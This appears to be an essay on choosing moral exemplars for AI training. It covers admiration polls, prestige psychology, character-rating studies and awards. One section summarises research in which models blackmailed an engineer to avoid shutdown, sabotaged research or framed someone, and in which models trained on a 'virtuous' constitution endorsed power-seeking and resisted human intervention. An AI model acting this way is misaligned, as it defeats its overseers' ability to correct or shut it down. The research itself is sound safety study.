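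Their paper describes the vote in one sentence, without specifying a voting rule, who may stand or who draws the boundaries of a zone. One clear advantage of voting over counting admirers is that opponents would matter. The 2,880 readers unimpressed by the donor could vote for somebody else. But they could hardly vote for the woman who cooks for her neighbour, because they have never heard of her. Voting also gives candidates and their supporters a reason to campaign. Berberich and Diepold illustrate Goodhart's law with school grades, but they apply it to the reward functions of machines and not to the election of exemplars.

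They also doubt their historical sources because the records are probably too small for a machine to learn from reliably, and the situations in them differ from modern ones. They therefore propose a modern "Plutarch", a collection of recordings of many members of the public responding to a standard set of situations. This is the better idea because it doesn't depend on fame, so an unknown nurse can contribute as much as a film star.

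Berberich and Diepold accept that these people would not always act well, but expect them to behave better than usual because they know someone is recording them. This helps a machine that copies actions, since a kind act is worth copying even if the person was showing off. But it could mislead a machine that infers goals. If people are kind because a camera is running, the goal that best explains their behaviour may be to look kind on camera.

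### Written principles and invented characters

No current AI system in the research literature appears to use fame or a vote to choose which real people it learns from, though a company could be doing this without publishing it. Developers do train models on which answers people prefer, but those people are judging text, not anyone's character.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, works from a written document instead. Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026) reported in January that the company had updated its "constitution" for Claude, which formalises how it trains the model to reason about values in new situations. Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026) discuss on the podcast *Scaling Laws* how the company uses this 20,000-word text in training.

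*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, May 2026) described some of that training. The researchers were trying to stop older Claude models from misbehaving in invented dilemmas, in which an AI system could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. In one method, they had Claude write many documents about the constitution, in the style of blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts, and trained a model on them. They added fictional stories about AI systems that behave well, in which the narrator describes the character's reasons and state of mind as well as its actions. Training on a large set of these documents and stories cut the rate of blackmail in one test from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories were not about blackmail.

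These exemplars are invented. The instructions for the documents barred Claude from mentioning anyone with credentials, because such a person either would not exist or would not have said what the document claimed. The rule was meant to prevent fabrication, but it also keeps celebrities' reputations out of the documents.

Another of their experiments is directly relevant to the 2018 design, in which a learner copies an exemplar's actions but not her reasons. Kutasov and colleagues first trained a model on about 10,000 examples of an AI system declining to misbehave in dilemmas much like those in the test. Misbehaviour fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. When they used responses more likely to include ethical reasoning, it fell to about 3 per cent. Training a model to give people thoughtful advice about their own dilemmas worked at least as well, with far less data. The evidence comes from one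 company's models and a limited set of tests, and the researchers are unsure what kind of story is needed. Still, it suggests that a machine could learn little from watching an excellent person, even for a long time, if it saw only her actions.

Written principles do not settle which traits a machine should have. In *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk*, Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026) trained models on three short constitutions. One described a virtuous Aristotelian agent with a sense of its own worth and its own projects, another described an agent subordinate to human authority, and the third was a general "helpful and harmless" text. The "virtuous" models resisted harmful requests about as well as the general ones and better than the subordinate ones. But they were also the most likely to endorse statements about wanting power, more capabilities or freedom from oversight, and they resisted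 human intervention in simulated workplaces more than the subordinate models did. The result depends partly on the choice of text, since a constitution that praises autonomy will tend to produce a model that endorses it. It is still a reason for caution about modeling machines on admirable people, because a trait that may be a virtue in a nurse, such as readiness to stand one's ground, may be dangerous in a very powerful machine.

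Someone also has to write the principles, and at Anthropic that is a small, unelected group. Claude itself writes many of the stories and documents. Its idea of a good character comes partly from the constitution and partly from the human writing it first trained on, which covers famous people heavily.

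## Gallup's poll of the most admired people, 1946 to 2020

Almost every year from 1946 to 2020, Gallup asked a cross-section of American adults to name the living man they admired most, and from 1948 the living woman as well. Interviewers offered no names. In 2000, according to Gallup's *Little Consensus on Most Admired Man This Year*, they asked for a man "that you have heard or read about", living in any part of the world, and then for a second choice. Time's *The Most Admired* quoted the same wording in the 1950s. The published rankings add first and second choices together.

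Presidents and first ladies usually finished first. Gallup (2020) counted 60 wins for the sitting president in 74 polls. Only three men finished first without ever being president: General Douglas MacArthur, Henry Kissinger and Pope John Paul II. Among women, a current or former first lady won 57 of 71 times. The exceptions include two women famous for helping the sick and poor, Mother Teresa and the Australian nurse Elizabeth Kenny, who treated polio patients and finished first in 1951.

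The ten most admired men in the 1958 poll included opponents in a confrontation over school desegregation. President Eisenhower came first, and Orval Faubus, the governor of Arkansas, was further down the list. The Encyclopedia of Arkansas' *Orval Eugene Faubus (1910–1994)* recounts that Faubus had tried to block the desegregation of Central High School in Little Rock the year before, and that Eisenhower had sent federal troops to enforce the Supreme Court's ruling.

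Many of the Americans who had heard of Faubus must have despised him, so fame alone does not explain his place. But the poll, like the formula that counts admirers, does not subtract those who despise a person, and in 2020 being named by 1 per cent of respondents was enough for a place in the top ten.

### How few people name the winner

In December 2020, 18 per cent of respondents named Donald Trump as the man they most admired, and 15 per cent named Barack Obama. Another 11 per cent named a male relative or friend, and 21 per cent had no opinion. Michelle Obama was the woman named most often, at 10 per cent, while 16 per cent named a relative or friend and 19 per cent had no opinion. This is still the latest poll on Gallup's *Most Admired Man Woman* page.

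In 2000, Bill Clinton and the pope led with only 6 per cent each, and a third of respondents could not name any man. The poll had 1,011 respondents and a margin of error of three percentage points, so it could not reliably separate the leaders from Billy Graham, who was sixth with 4 per cent.

The order also depends on how the votes split. Trump finished first in 2020, although his approval rating was about as low as in 2017 and 2018, when he finished second to Obama. In 2020, 48 per cent of Republicans named Trump, and no other public figure got more than 2 per cent of them. Democrats split between Obama (32 per cent), Joe Biden (13 per cent) and the infectious disease specialist Anthony Fauci (5 per cent). A year earlier, 41 per cent of Democrats had named Obama. So Trump could finish first partly because Democrats spread their votes across more people.

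### Thinking of a name and choosing it

To answer an open question, a respondent has to think of some people and then pick one of them. Roughly, then:

share who name a person = share who think of that person × share of those who then choose him or her

Suppose 60 per cent of respondents think of the president and a quarter of those choose him, so he gets 15 per cent. If one respondent in a thousand thinks of a particular surgeon, and everyone who thinks of her chooses her, she gets 0.1 per cent, which is one person in a typical Gallup sample. The president finishes far ahead because many more people think of him, even though those who think of the surgeon are four times as likely to choose her.

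Gallup wrote in 2000 that an unprompted question favors people who are in the news and easy to recall, and that this is why presidents and first ladies usually rank at or near the top. In a history of the poll's first fifty years, Gallup described the winners as the people with the highest "top-of-mind, positive imagery".

The word "positive" matters too, because the poll does measure esteem, though mostly among the few people who come to mind. Richard Nixon finished first every year from 1969 to 1972, then lost to Kissinger, his secretary of state, in 1973, the year of the Watergate hearings. Nixon was surely no harder to think of that year. Gallup notes that when a sitting president fails to win, it is usually because he is politically unpopular.

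### Who decides which names come to mind

Few respondents have met a president, so how easily one comes to mind depends largely on news coverage. Research on media salience began with political issues. Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw wanted to test an idea from the political scientist Bernard Cohen, who doubted that the press could often tell people what to think but called it "stunningly successful in telling its readers what to think about". The idea is now known as agenda setting.

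*The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972) reports interviews with 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, during the 1968 presidential campaign. Undecided voters were presumably more open to what they read and heard. The interviewers asked each voter to name the key issues, regardless of what politicians were saying. The researchers also coded the political coverage in the nine newspapers, magazines and news broadcasts that supplied nearly all the town's political news. The emphasis that major news items gave to the main issues correlated at 0.967 with the emphasis voters gave them.

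McCombs and Shaw checked whether voters were simply following news about the candidate they leaned towards. They compared voters' priorities with all the news and with news about the voters' own side. The priorities matched all the news more closely in 18 of 24 comparisons.

McCombs and Shaw acknowledged that a correlation doesn't prove influence. Editors might have been giving readers what already interested them, or both might have been reacting to the same events. They thought both explanations unlikely, because voters had hardly any other way of following a national campaign and earlier studies had found that journalists and audiences disagree about what is newsworthy. Still, the correlation of 0.967 is less impressive than it looks, because it compares voters as a group with the press as a whole on a handful of issues, and does not match any individual's views with what she read. According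 to *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News*, the many studies that followed left researchers divided even about the direction of causation.

There is less evidence on people than on issues, but it is closer to Gallup's question. In *Agenda-Setting Effects and Attitude Strength*, Kiousis and McCombs (2004) looked at 11 American public figures in 1996, including Hillary Clinton, Colin Powell and Louis Farrakhan, the leader of the Nation of Islam. They counted 1,246 stories in seven news outlets over five months and compared the counts with a national survey in which 1,714 people rated each figure from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Figures who got more coverage tended to be more widely recognized, with a median correlation of 0.58 across the outlets. The correlation was 0.81 with the share of people who had a non-neutral view, and 0.70 with the share who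 gave a rating of exactly 0 or 100.

That last measure counts devotion and loathing together. Nearly half the respondents gave Farrakhan one of the two extreme scores. If coverage produces strong feelings of both kinds, a poll of admiration alone will record only the devotion, which may be how Faubus made the list. However, 11 people is a small sample, and reporters also seek out figures who already provoke strong feelings.

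Coverage may also affect what people believe about someone's character. In *Candidate Images in Spanish Elections*, McCombs, Llamas and colleagues (1997) found that newspapers, television news and political advertising influenced how voters saw local candidates in 1995. Kiousis and McCombs cite a later study of the 1996 Spanish general election, which found a median correlation of 0.72 between how favourably the media and voters described candidates' qualities, including integrity.

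### When the president changes

A change of president offers a rough natural test, because it puts one man at the centre of the news and removes another without changing either man's character. Twelve men became president between 1953 and 2017, and all but Gerald Ford and Donald Trump finished first in the poll in the year they took office. Lyndon Johnson came first in 1963 although he had taken office only on 22 November. The effect also fades after presidents leave office, when Gallup reports that only Eisenhower and Obama received 10 per cent or more.

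The test is imperfect. Americans elect presidents partly because they already admire them, and Eisenhower had finished first before he took office. Presidents also have a chance to do admirable things in office, and some people may respect any president because of the position. George W. Bush rose from 1 per cent in 1999 to first place in 2001, but the September 11 attacks happened in between.

Smaller movements in the 1990s are easier to interpret. The figures are percentages of respondents, with first and second choices combined.

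| Answer (men) | 1993 | 1994 | 1995 | 1999 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bill Clinton | 20 | 13 | 17 | 10 | 6 |
| Colin Powell | 3 | 3 | 9 | 2 | 5 |
| Jimmy Carter | 1 | 9 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Al Gore | – | – | – | – | 5 |
| Friend or relative | 10 | 10 | 13 | 10 | 5 |
| Nobody or no opinion | 22 | 33 | 31 | 25 | 33 |

In almost eight years as vice president, Gore did not make the list until December 2000, after the disputed election had dominated the news for five weeks. Powell's share more than doubled in the same poll, and Gallup said this was undoubtedly because Bush announced him as the next secretary of state during the interviews. Carter's share peaked in 1994 after his peace missions to North Korea and Haiti, which gave people good reason to admire him. He cannot have become a much worse person by the following December, but his share was back to 2 per cent.

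First ladies won 57 times, 39 of them after leaving the White House. The two who won most often stayed in public life. Eleanor Roosevelt chaired the United Nations Commission on Human Rights, and Hillary Clinton became a senator, secretary of state and presidential candidate. Their record suggests that attention matters more than position.

### The case for watching whom others watch

Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White make a serious case in *The evolution of prestige* (2001) that paying attention to the people others look up to is a sensible way to learn. Jiménez and Mesoudi review later research in *Prestige-biased social learning* (2019).

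A young man who wants to learn to hunt large animals can't tell whom to copy by watching a few hunts, because a good hunter often comes home with nothing and a poor one sometimes gets lucky. But he can see whom other people watch, help and listen to. Henrich and Gil-White propose that people defer to skilled individuals in exchange for the chance to learn from them. This deference is voluntary, unlike submission to a bully, and people give something up to offer it, so it is evidence of skill. The young man can avoid years of trial and error by copying a hunter who receives it. Since he doesn't know which of the hunter's habits bring success, he may copy all of them, including carrying a useless magic charm.

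The shortcut works only if the learner wants to learn to hunt. Some of the people who defer to the hunter must also have seen him hunt and formed their opinions at least partly on their own. Otherwise, ninety-nine of a hundred followers may simply have copied the opinion of one.

In small communities, where these conditions come closest to holding, prestige sometimes follows skill. Among the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, men with a better reputation as hunters did better in an archery contest, could pull a stronger bow and knew more animal calls, though they did not have sharper eyesight. Among the Tsimane of the Bolivian Amazon, better hunters received more respect. But when other researchers asked Tsimane villagers to list the important men in their village and say why, 72 per cent of the nominations went to holders of formal positions and only 2.5 per cent to men described as knowledgeable.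 Like Gallup's respondents, the villagers mostly named office-holders, though they were asked about importance, not admiration. Jiménez and Mesoudi conclude that it is hard to say convincingly whether prestige and skill go together, because many of the studies measured one or the other poorly.

*Human prestige psychology can promote adaptive inequality in social influence* (Morgan, Watson and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 800 people, who were recruited online and put in groups of ten. On each trial, participants saw 80 dots for one second and judged whether more were blue or yellow. In 40 of the trials, they then had to copy a group member's answer. To help them choose, they saw how often each member had been copied so far, which was the measure of prestige, and how accurate each had been on recent trials. Some groups saw accuracy on only the last trial, others on the last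 three, five or ten.

Participants who saw ten trials gave prestige 0.4 times as much weight as accuracy, while those who saw one trial gave it more than three times as much. The theory predicts this, since people need a shortcut most when they can't judge skill directly. But prestige was least informative about skill in these poorly informed groups. The link between the two was weak and uncertain there, though it was clear in every other condition, and several poor performers attracted many followers. Poorly informed participants had conferred the prestige that other poorly informed participants then relied on. Popularity also reinforced itself, because participants were very sensitive to differences in prestige. The researchers estimated that someone copied twice as often as another person received nearly seven times as much weight for it.

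Other experiments have had mixed results on how careful people are. In a game about designing virtual arrowheads, players kept using prestige even after they could see everyone's scores, although prestige was unrelated to success. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, a later review, cites work in which participants followed prestige only when it was a reliable sign of success and they had no direct information. Three- and four-year-olds copied the preferences of an adult whom bystanders had been watching, but in one study they did so only for the kind of thing, food or toys, that the adult had been choosing at the time. If adults were this selective, they would not admire a swimmer's honesty because of her swimming.

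These experiments all concern skill or taste, which are not virtues. The best link to goodness is generosity, which both experiments and field observations have connected with prestige. *Formalising prestige bias* explains why generosity could be a useful sign of success, because someone with very little can't easily give much away. In a village, the person everybody looks up to may well be generous, and the neighbours know whether they were given any meat. But an heir can give away a fortune without having any skill, and a distant public sees the announcement of a gift but not what it cost the giver.

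### What mass media change

Barkow, O'Gorman and Rendell argue in *Are the New Mass Media Subverting Cultural Transmission?* (2012) that the media appear to interfere with how people evolved to learn from high-status individuals. In Cato Unbound's *Reply to Sanchez* (2016), the anthropologist Jerome Barkow describes celebrities as strangers whose prestige far exceeds that of anyone local. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci agrees with him about pop stars and athletes, but points out in Cato Unbound's *Kanye West, the Internet, and Cultural Evolution* (2016) that mass media, including print, were creating such celebrities well before the internet. Gallup's results support her on the timing, since the sitting president was already winning most years in the 1950s.

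Because respondents know public figures through mass media, they meet neither of the conditions that concern observers. Hardly anyone who names a president knows him personally, and respondents have mostly seen the same footage, as the swimmer's admirers had. If 180 people in a sample of a thousand name the same man, they may be repeating what a few dozen reporters and campaign staff chose to show them. They are probably most like the participants who saw a single trial, because they have very little direct evidence and a lot of information about who is popular.

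*Prestige*, a book chapter on influencers and celebrities, finds that they influence people only in specific conditions. In one experiment that Jiménez and Mesoudi describe, people liked a quotation no more when the researchers attributed it to a famous person such as Vincent van Gogh than when they attributed it to an invented Winston Perkins. But readers can judge a quotation for themselves, which they can't do with a stranger's private conduct.

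### Using the list to look for exemplars

Someone looking for moral exemplars could still use Gallup's lists to find candidates to investigate. Nelson Mandela was in the top ten 20 times and Mother Teresa 18 times, and both are reasonable people to read about. Faubus is also worth reading about, though not as a moral exemplar. Telling them apart takes evidence about what they did and a view of right and wrong, and the poll provides neither. The rankings are more useful to a historian who wants to know which public figures Americans had in mind and admired in a given December.

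The answers that Gallup groups together as "friend or relative" are the most promising for finding good people. The phrase "heard or read about" in Gallup's question discourages these answers, but in 2020 more people named a woman they knew personally than named Michelle Obama. They had probably seen the woman tired, ill or short of money, though they were also judging someone they loved. Nearly every one of them named a different woman, so none of these women could appear in the ranking.

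## How people rate the character of the famous and of those they know

Gallup's respondents had to think of names themselves, which favoured presidents. Psychologists can avoid that problem by supplying the names and asking directly about character. In 2012, Jeremy Frimer and colleagues published a study in which 102 social scientists rated the moral character of people from *Time* magazine's lists of the most influential. The magazine's editors had chosen people for their influence, good or bad, so those rated included villains as well as heroes. In *Liberals and Conservatives Rely on Common Moral Foundations When Making Moral Judgments*, Frimer, Biesanz and colleagues (2013) list Gandhi, the Iranian human rights lawyer Shirin Ebadi, Martin Luther King, Mother Teresa, Nelson Mandela and Rosa Parks among those rated near the top.

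The 2012 team then analysed speeches and interviews by the 15 people rated highest and the 15 rated lowest. They looked for two motives, agency (roughly, getting power or success for oneself) and communion (caring about other people). The top group tended to treat power as a way to help others, while the bottom group treated it as a way to get more power.

The difference is striking, but it comes from what these figures said in public, and a tyrant could also learn to talk about helping others. King's speeches are also a large part of why people admire him, so they can hardly serve as independent evidence that his admirers are right.

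### Liberals, conservatives and Ronald Reagan

The 2012 raters were Canadian academics, who are probably mostly liberal, so they may have picked out liberal heroes. Frimer and colleagues therefore repeated the exercise in the United States with 40 figures from *Time*'s lists for the twentieth century. They recruited 177 professors from colleges that students had described as very liberal or very conservative. The professors saw a photograph of each figure and a neutral line from Wikipedia, then rated how far the figure was "a highly moral person", from −3 (precisely unlike a moral exemplar) to 3 (precisely like one). They skipped anyone they did not know. Another 222 Americans, recruited online for 25 cents each, did the same.

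Of the 40 people the professors rated, Mother Teresa had the highest average and Hitler had the lowest. All 40 had enormous influence, so influence alone is a poor measure of goodness. But the professors didn't need a theory of virtue to tell the two apart, and their politics made no detectable difference to how they rated Hitler.

Politics mattered more elsewhere. Strongly liberal professors put Mandela, Gandhi and King at the top, while strongly conservative ones chose Mother Teresa, Ronald Reagan and Pope John Paul II. Seven people were in the top 15 for both. Across all 40 figures, the ratings of strong liberals and strong conservatives correlated at 0.35 among professors and 0.76 among the public. (Both numbers are a statistical model's estimates for people at the two ends of the political scale.)

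Some of the disagreement was over Reagan. Professors' ratings of him rose by an average of 0.65 points with each step to the right on a seven-point political scale. From one end of the scale to the other, that is a difference of almost four points out of a possible six. Ratings of Margaret Sanger, the birth control campaigner, fell just as steeply. Mother Teresa's ratings changed by only 0.10 points per step, and the average change for all 40 people, ignoring direction, was 0.23.

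Surprisingly, the public agreed more than the experts did. The professors may have had firmer political views, given how the researchers chose their colleges. Alternatively, people who know little about a historical figure may rely on the same reputation, and so agree with one another more than well-informed people would. The public also gave conspicuously high ratings to Bruce Lee, the martial arts star. That looks like the halo effect, although the researchers did not test for it.

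### What the ratings followed

To find out what separated the heroes from the villains, Frimer and colleagues asked a different group of 100 professors to judge how far each figure had promoted or undermined five things: care for others, fairness, loyalty to one's group, respect for authority, and purity, which covers chastity, wholesomeness and control of desires. The scale ran from −2 to 2.

Among politically neutral professors, an extra point for care went with about one extra point for moral character (1.02). The increase was almost the same for fairness (1.04) and somewhat larger for purity (1.35). Loyalty made no reliable difference. Liberals gave lower ratings to people who had promoted authority, while conservatives rated them neither reliably higher nor reliably lower. The public's ratings followed much the same pattern.

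So the raters were not just rewarding power or celebrity, and most of what they valued is reasonable to value in a person. Figures who scored high on care almost always scored high on fairness too (the correlation was 0.92), so the ratings do not show which quality the raters were responding to. They also do not show that the highly rated figures really were caring. The 100 professors who judged care had learned about these figures from the same kinds of books and news reports as the 177 who judged character, so if biographers had exaggerated someone's kindness, both of his scores would have gone up.

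### Students in 37 countries

*"Heroes" and "Villains" of World History across Cultures* (Hanke, Liu and colleagues, 2015) reports the World History Survey, in which 6,902 university students in 37 countries rated 40 historical figures. Students in at least two countries had often named these figures in earlier surveys, except for some religious founders, whom the researchers added.

The students rated how positive or negative their feelings were about each person, from 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral. This is not a moral question, and the results reflect that. Albert Einstein received the highest rating, and the students rated Bill Gates above Confucius, whom Zagzebski chose as her example of a sage. The students were also told to rate everybody, "even if you don't know much about them".

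The last column of the table shows the share of the variation in ratings that was between countries. The rest was between students in the same country, so a low number means that nationality mattered little.

| Figure | Average rating (1 to 7) | Variation between countries |
|---|---|---|
| Albert Einstein | 6.11 | 6% |
| Mother Teresa | 6.07 | 8% |
| Mahatma Gandhi | 5.90 | 13% |
| Nelson Mandela | 5.48 | 9% |
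| Abraham Lincoln | 5.18 | 19% |
| Bill Gates | 4.95 | 9% |
| Confucius | 4.75 | 11% |
| Mao Zedong | 3.50 | 19% |
| Saddam Hussein | 2.41 | 27% |
| Osama bin Laden | 2.17 | 25% |
| Adolf Hitler | 1.76 | 16% |

Students in different countries agreed most closely about scientists, and fairly closely about people who had worked for peace or helped the poor. They agreed less about villains. Differences between countries accounted for an average of 18 per cent of the variation in ratings of the eight lowest-rated people, compared with 10 per cent for the eight highest-rated. Students in Muslim countries rated Saddam Hussein and bin Laden less negatively than students elsewhere did.

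Hanke and colleagues also grouped the students by their overall pattern of answers. About three-quarters fell into two groups that rated humanitarians very highly and tyrants very low, and differed mainly over religious figures. Another 16 per cent, whom the researchers called "Political Realists", also admired scientists and humanitarians but were somewhat positive about communist dictators and conquerors. Almost all the Chinese students belonged to this group. A committee drawn from all 37 countries could therefore probably agree to list Gandhi as an exemplar, but might have more trouble agreeing to exclude Mao.

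The samples were all university students, who may have agreed about Gandhi partly because schools in many countries teach a similar version of his life.

### Highly rated people whose reputations have changed

Raters who know someone only through reputation can all agree and still be wrong. Later evidence has complicated the reputations of several people near the top of these rankings. Professors rated John Paul II among the ten highest of Frimer's 40 figures. In November 2020, a Vatican report found that he had made Theodore McCarrick archbishop of Washington in 2000 despite a cardinal's warning about allegations of sexual misconduct against McCarrick. The pope had believed McCarrick's denial. McCarrick lost his status as a priest in 2019, after a church court found him guilty of sexual abuse.

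Lech Wałęsa, who led the Solidarity trade union against Poland's communist government, was also in the top ten. In January 2017, Poland's Institute of National Remembrance announced that handwriting experts had confirmed files in which he agreed to inform for the secret police in the early 1970s. Wałęsa denies it. Even if the files are genuine, some people may think no less of him, because he later took great risks to oppose the same regime.

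Gandhi's case is different because the evidence had been in print for decades when the professors rated him. As a young lawyer in South Africa, he had written contemptuous remarks about Black Africans. The University of Ghana removed a statue of him in December 2018 after staff and students objected to those remarks. The professors may not have read the remarks, or may have decided that his later life outweighed them.

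None of this makes any of these men comparable to Hitler. But Gandhi and Hitler are easy to tell apart, and including such easy cases in a study raises the agreement between raters. Someone choosing exemplars has to make finer distinctions among people who all have excellent reputations, and a high correlation across saints and tyrants is weak evidence that raters can do that well.

### What acquaintances can see

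People who know someone personally have seen things that a biographer never learns. In *Agreement on the perception of moral character*, Helzer, Furr and colleagues (2014) tested how far such people agree about a person's character. They recruited 173 students and local residents in North Carolina, who rated themselves on 41 statements about honesty, fairness, compassion, temperance and morality in general. A total of 493 friends, relatives and colleagues rated them on the same statements.

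People's ratings of their own character correlated at 0.36 with those of an acquaintance picked at random. Ratings by two acquaintances of the same person correlated at only 0.24. Both correlations would be zero if ratings depended only on the rater, so raters agreed to some extent about who had better character, but far from perfectly.

The figures for the famous look much better at first sight. At the middle of the political scale, the professors' average ratings of *Time*'s figures had a reliability of 0.98. That number describes the average of many raters, though, and an average becomes more stable as the number of raters grows. If any two raters correlate at r, then an average of k raters has a reliability of

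k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

About 138 professors rated each of the 40 figures. With that many raters, even Helzer's r of 0.24 would give a reliability of 0.98, so the 0.98 doesn't show whether individual professors agreed more strongly than acquaintances do. With two raters the reliability would be 0.39, and with eight it would be 0.72. Few private people have 138 acquaintances who could fill in a questionnaire about their honesty, but eight is possible. These calculations assume that raters' errors are independent.

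Acquaintances agreed much more about a person's temperance (for example, rarely overindulging) than about their honesty. The correlation between two acquaintances' ratings was 0.35 for temperance and 0.09 for honesty. Heavy drinking is easy to see, but to catch a lie, as Sun and Schwitzgebel (2025) point out in *The Prospects and Challenges of Measuring a Person's Overall Moral Goodness*, an observer has to know the truth and notice that someone is misrepresenting it. They expect compassion to be harder to hide, but in Helzer's study people and their acquaintances agreed least about it (0.15).

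Agreement between raters also varied by group. Two acquaintances' ratings of the same person correlated at 0.36 among the local residents but at only 0.08, close to zero, among the students. A student's mother and new room-mate may have seen the student behave quite differently.

### Friends are not neutral witnesses

Helzer and colleagues checked whether a halo effect had produced the agreement. They asked the acquaintances how much they liked the person and enjoyed their company, then removed the effect of those answers. The correlations hardly changed. The team also argued that people had not simply talked their friends into a good opinion. If they had, agreement should have been strongest for the most desirable traits, but it was weaker for those traits.

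That is good evidence that acquaintances see something real. Some bias remains, because participants nominated their own raters, and few people would nominate an enemy. Sun and Schwitzgebel cite research showing that friends' reports tend to be even more flattering than self-reports. Their ideal witness knows a person well without particularly liking them, but such witnesses are rare because people usually like those they know well.

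Acquaintances may also be unwilling to say what they know. Some fear that the person will find out, and others feel that passing moral judgment on a friend is mean. Sun and Schwitzgebel also describe how the better of two people can get the lower score. A good person may talk openly about her failings, so that her friends know all of them, while a worse one hides his. People's ratings of themselves can be misleading too. In one study Sun and Schwitzgebel cite, prisoners rated themselves above the average member of the community on every good quality except obeying the law.

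They suggest asking people from different parts of someone's life, such as one friend, one partner and one colleague. This would help most in rating someone who behaves well only when it benefits them. A manager who is charming to his friends and cruel to his assistants would seem to have an excellent character if only his friends rated him.

Newer studies mostly support the view that people who know each other well can judge each other's character to some extent. *Agreement and Similarity in Self-Other Perceptions of Moral Character* reports moderately high agreement within well-acquainted pairs on honesty, humility and proneness to guilt. Participants tended to assume that their friends were as moral as themselves, but the agreement remained after the researchers allowed for this. Pringle, Sun and Carlson, in *What is the moral person like?*, used ratings of 458 people to separate three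 things: what a person and her acquaintances agree on, what only she believes about herself, and what only they believe about her. What only the acquaintances believe could be an insight she lacks or a mistake they share, and the ratings alone can't show which.

A team led by William Fleeson asked people to think of acquaintances they considered immoral, average or exceptionally good. Kara-Yakoubian (2024), in *What traits make someone morally exceptional?*, reports that participants largely agreed that the exceptional ones were empathetic and cared about being moral. Conservatives were more likely than liberals to associate exceptional goodness with loyalty, purity and respect for authority. In the last of the three studies, participants listed acquaintances for an unrelated purpose before learning that they would sort them by morality, so they could not pick people to fit a stereotype.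 But they still decided who counted as exceptional, so the results describe what people believe about those they think are good, which is not quite the same as what good people are like.

### Whether virtue brings status

If good people tended to rise in the esteem of those around them, someone looking for exemplars could start with people of high standing. In *Does Virtue Lead to Status?*, Bai, Ho and Yan (2020) tested whether good people do rise in this way. They distinguished three routes to status: virtue, which earns admiration; competence, which earns respect; and dominance, which makes people afraid. They developed a 15-item questionnaire to measure the three separately. Virtue, competence and dominance each predicted status at work independently of the other two (summarised in Bai, Lin and colleagues, 2024).

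These studies give only weak support for using status as a sign of virtue. Everyone may defer to a colleague because she is kind, brilliant at her job, or frightening, and someone who sees only the deference cannot tell which. The studies also measure virtue as other people perceive it, which a halo effect could inflate.

*Do status incentives undermine morality-based status attainment?* (2020) reports experiments and a survey in which good behaviour earned people less status when they stood to gain status from it, because it seemed less authentic. The effect was stronger among observers for whom being moral was an important part of their own identity. But observers can discount a good deed in this way only if they know about the reward, and people who are promoting themselves have reason to conceal it.

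### Medals for people nobody has heard of

Zagzebski wanted to compare exemplars chosen by admiration with those chosen in other ways. Public awards are one such way. The governor general of Canada gives decorations for bravery to people who have risked their lives for others, and at the time of the research also gave the Caring Canadian Award to volunteers who had helped others for years. Most recipients are unknown outside their communities.

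In 2007, Lawrence Walker and Jeremy Frimer published a study of 50 people who had received awards, half for bravery and half for caring. They matched each one with a person of similar background who had no such award. Everyone completed personality questionnaires and told their life story in a long interview. The awardees' stories contained more episodes in which something good came out of a bad event, and more people who had helped them when they were young. Those honoured for caring were more nurturing and more optimistic than those honoured for bravery.

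A difference between the groups does not show that character caused the good deeds. Some awardees may have come to see their lives as stories of redemption after the country gave them a medal. The comparison group may also have included someone just as good who was never nominated, which would make the groups look more alike than they should.

Walker (2023) discusses a deeper objection from philosophers such as John Doris and Gilbert Harman, who argue that situations explain behaviour, heroic or wicked, much better than personality does. Walker describes a study that tested this by checking whether recipients of the caring award shared a distinctive type of personality. The objection is more plausible for bravery than for caring. A man who pulls a stranger from a burning car has done something admirable, but he had to be driving past, and his medal is little evidence of whether he is patient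 with his children. Someone who has visited the sick every week for twenty years has chosen to continue about a thousand times, which is harder to explain by the situation alone.

Such an award has a large advantage over counting admirers as a way to find exemplars. It is based on something a person did, which officials can check with witnesses, and the number of people who have heard about it doesn't matter. The caring award is also closer to what most learners need, because they are more likely to have a sick neighbour than to pass a burning car.

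Awards based on nominations probably favour people with educated friends, because writing a nomination takes time and some skill with words. A prestigious award could also become a worse measure of goodness as people try to win it, an example of Goodhart's law. Still, a woman who cooks for her sick neighbour could be nominated even if only three people know about it, because only one of them has to send in a form.

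## Abbé Pierre, admired for decades and accused after his death

Few people in the twentieth century had a stronger claim to be called a moral exemplar than the French priest Abbé Pierre. Born Henri Grouès to a prosperous family in Lyon, he helped Jews and political fugitives escape to Switzerland during the German occupation and sat in parliament after the war. In 1949 he founded Emmaus, a movement that serves poor and homeless people. In the harsh winter of 1954, his radio appeal for an "uprising of kindness" towards homeless people raised 500 million francs. He came first in an annual poll of France's favourite personalities more than a dozen times (Coppen, 2024, *French priest Abbé Pierre accused of sexual assault*). He died in 2007, aged 94.

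This reputation was based on real work. Emmaus International now has 425 member associations in 41 countries. People could hear the appeal, visit an Emmaus community and see the people it housed, but they could not see how Abbé Pierre behaved when he was alone with a secretary or a volunteer.

### The testimonies

In June 2023, Emmaus France received a first-hand account of a sexual assault by Abbé Pierre. Emmaus International, Emmaus France and the Abbé Pierre Foundation then hired Groupe Egaé, a firm that specialises in preventing sexual violence, to investigate the extent of the problem. One of the firm's directors interviewed 12 people, and *Rapport d'enquête* (De Haas, 2024) presented testimony about seven women. Emmaus published the report in July 2024 and asked other witnesses to come forward. Two more reports followed, and in July 2025 the firm described the accounts its helpline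 had received since then.

| Published | People | Dates of the alleged acts | Most serious allegations |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 7 | Late 1970s to 2005 | Touching women's breasts and a forced kiss; one woman was 16 or 17 when it began |
| September 2024 | 17 | 1951 to 2006 | Forced sexual acts on a woman looking for housing; assault of a girl aged 8 or 9 |
| January 2025 | 9 | 1960s to 2000s | Penetration of an underage boy; assault of a member of his own family |
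| July 2025 | 12 | 1950s to 2000s | Abuse of minors, including a girl of 10 |

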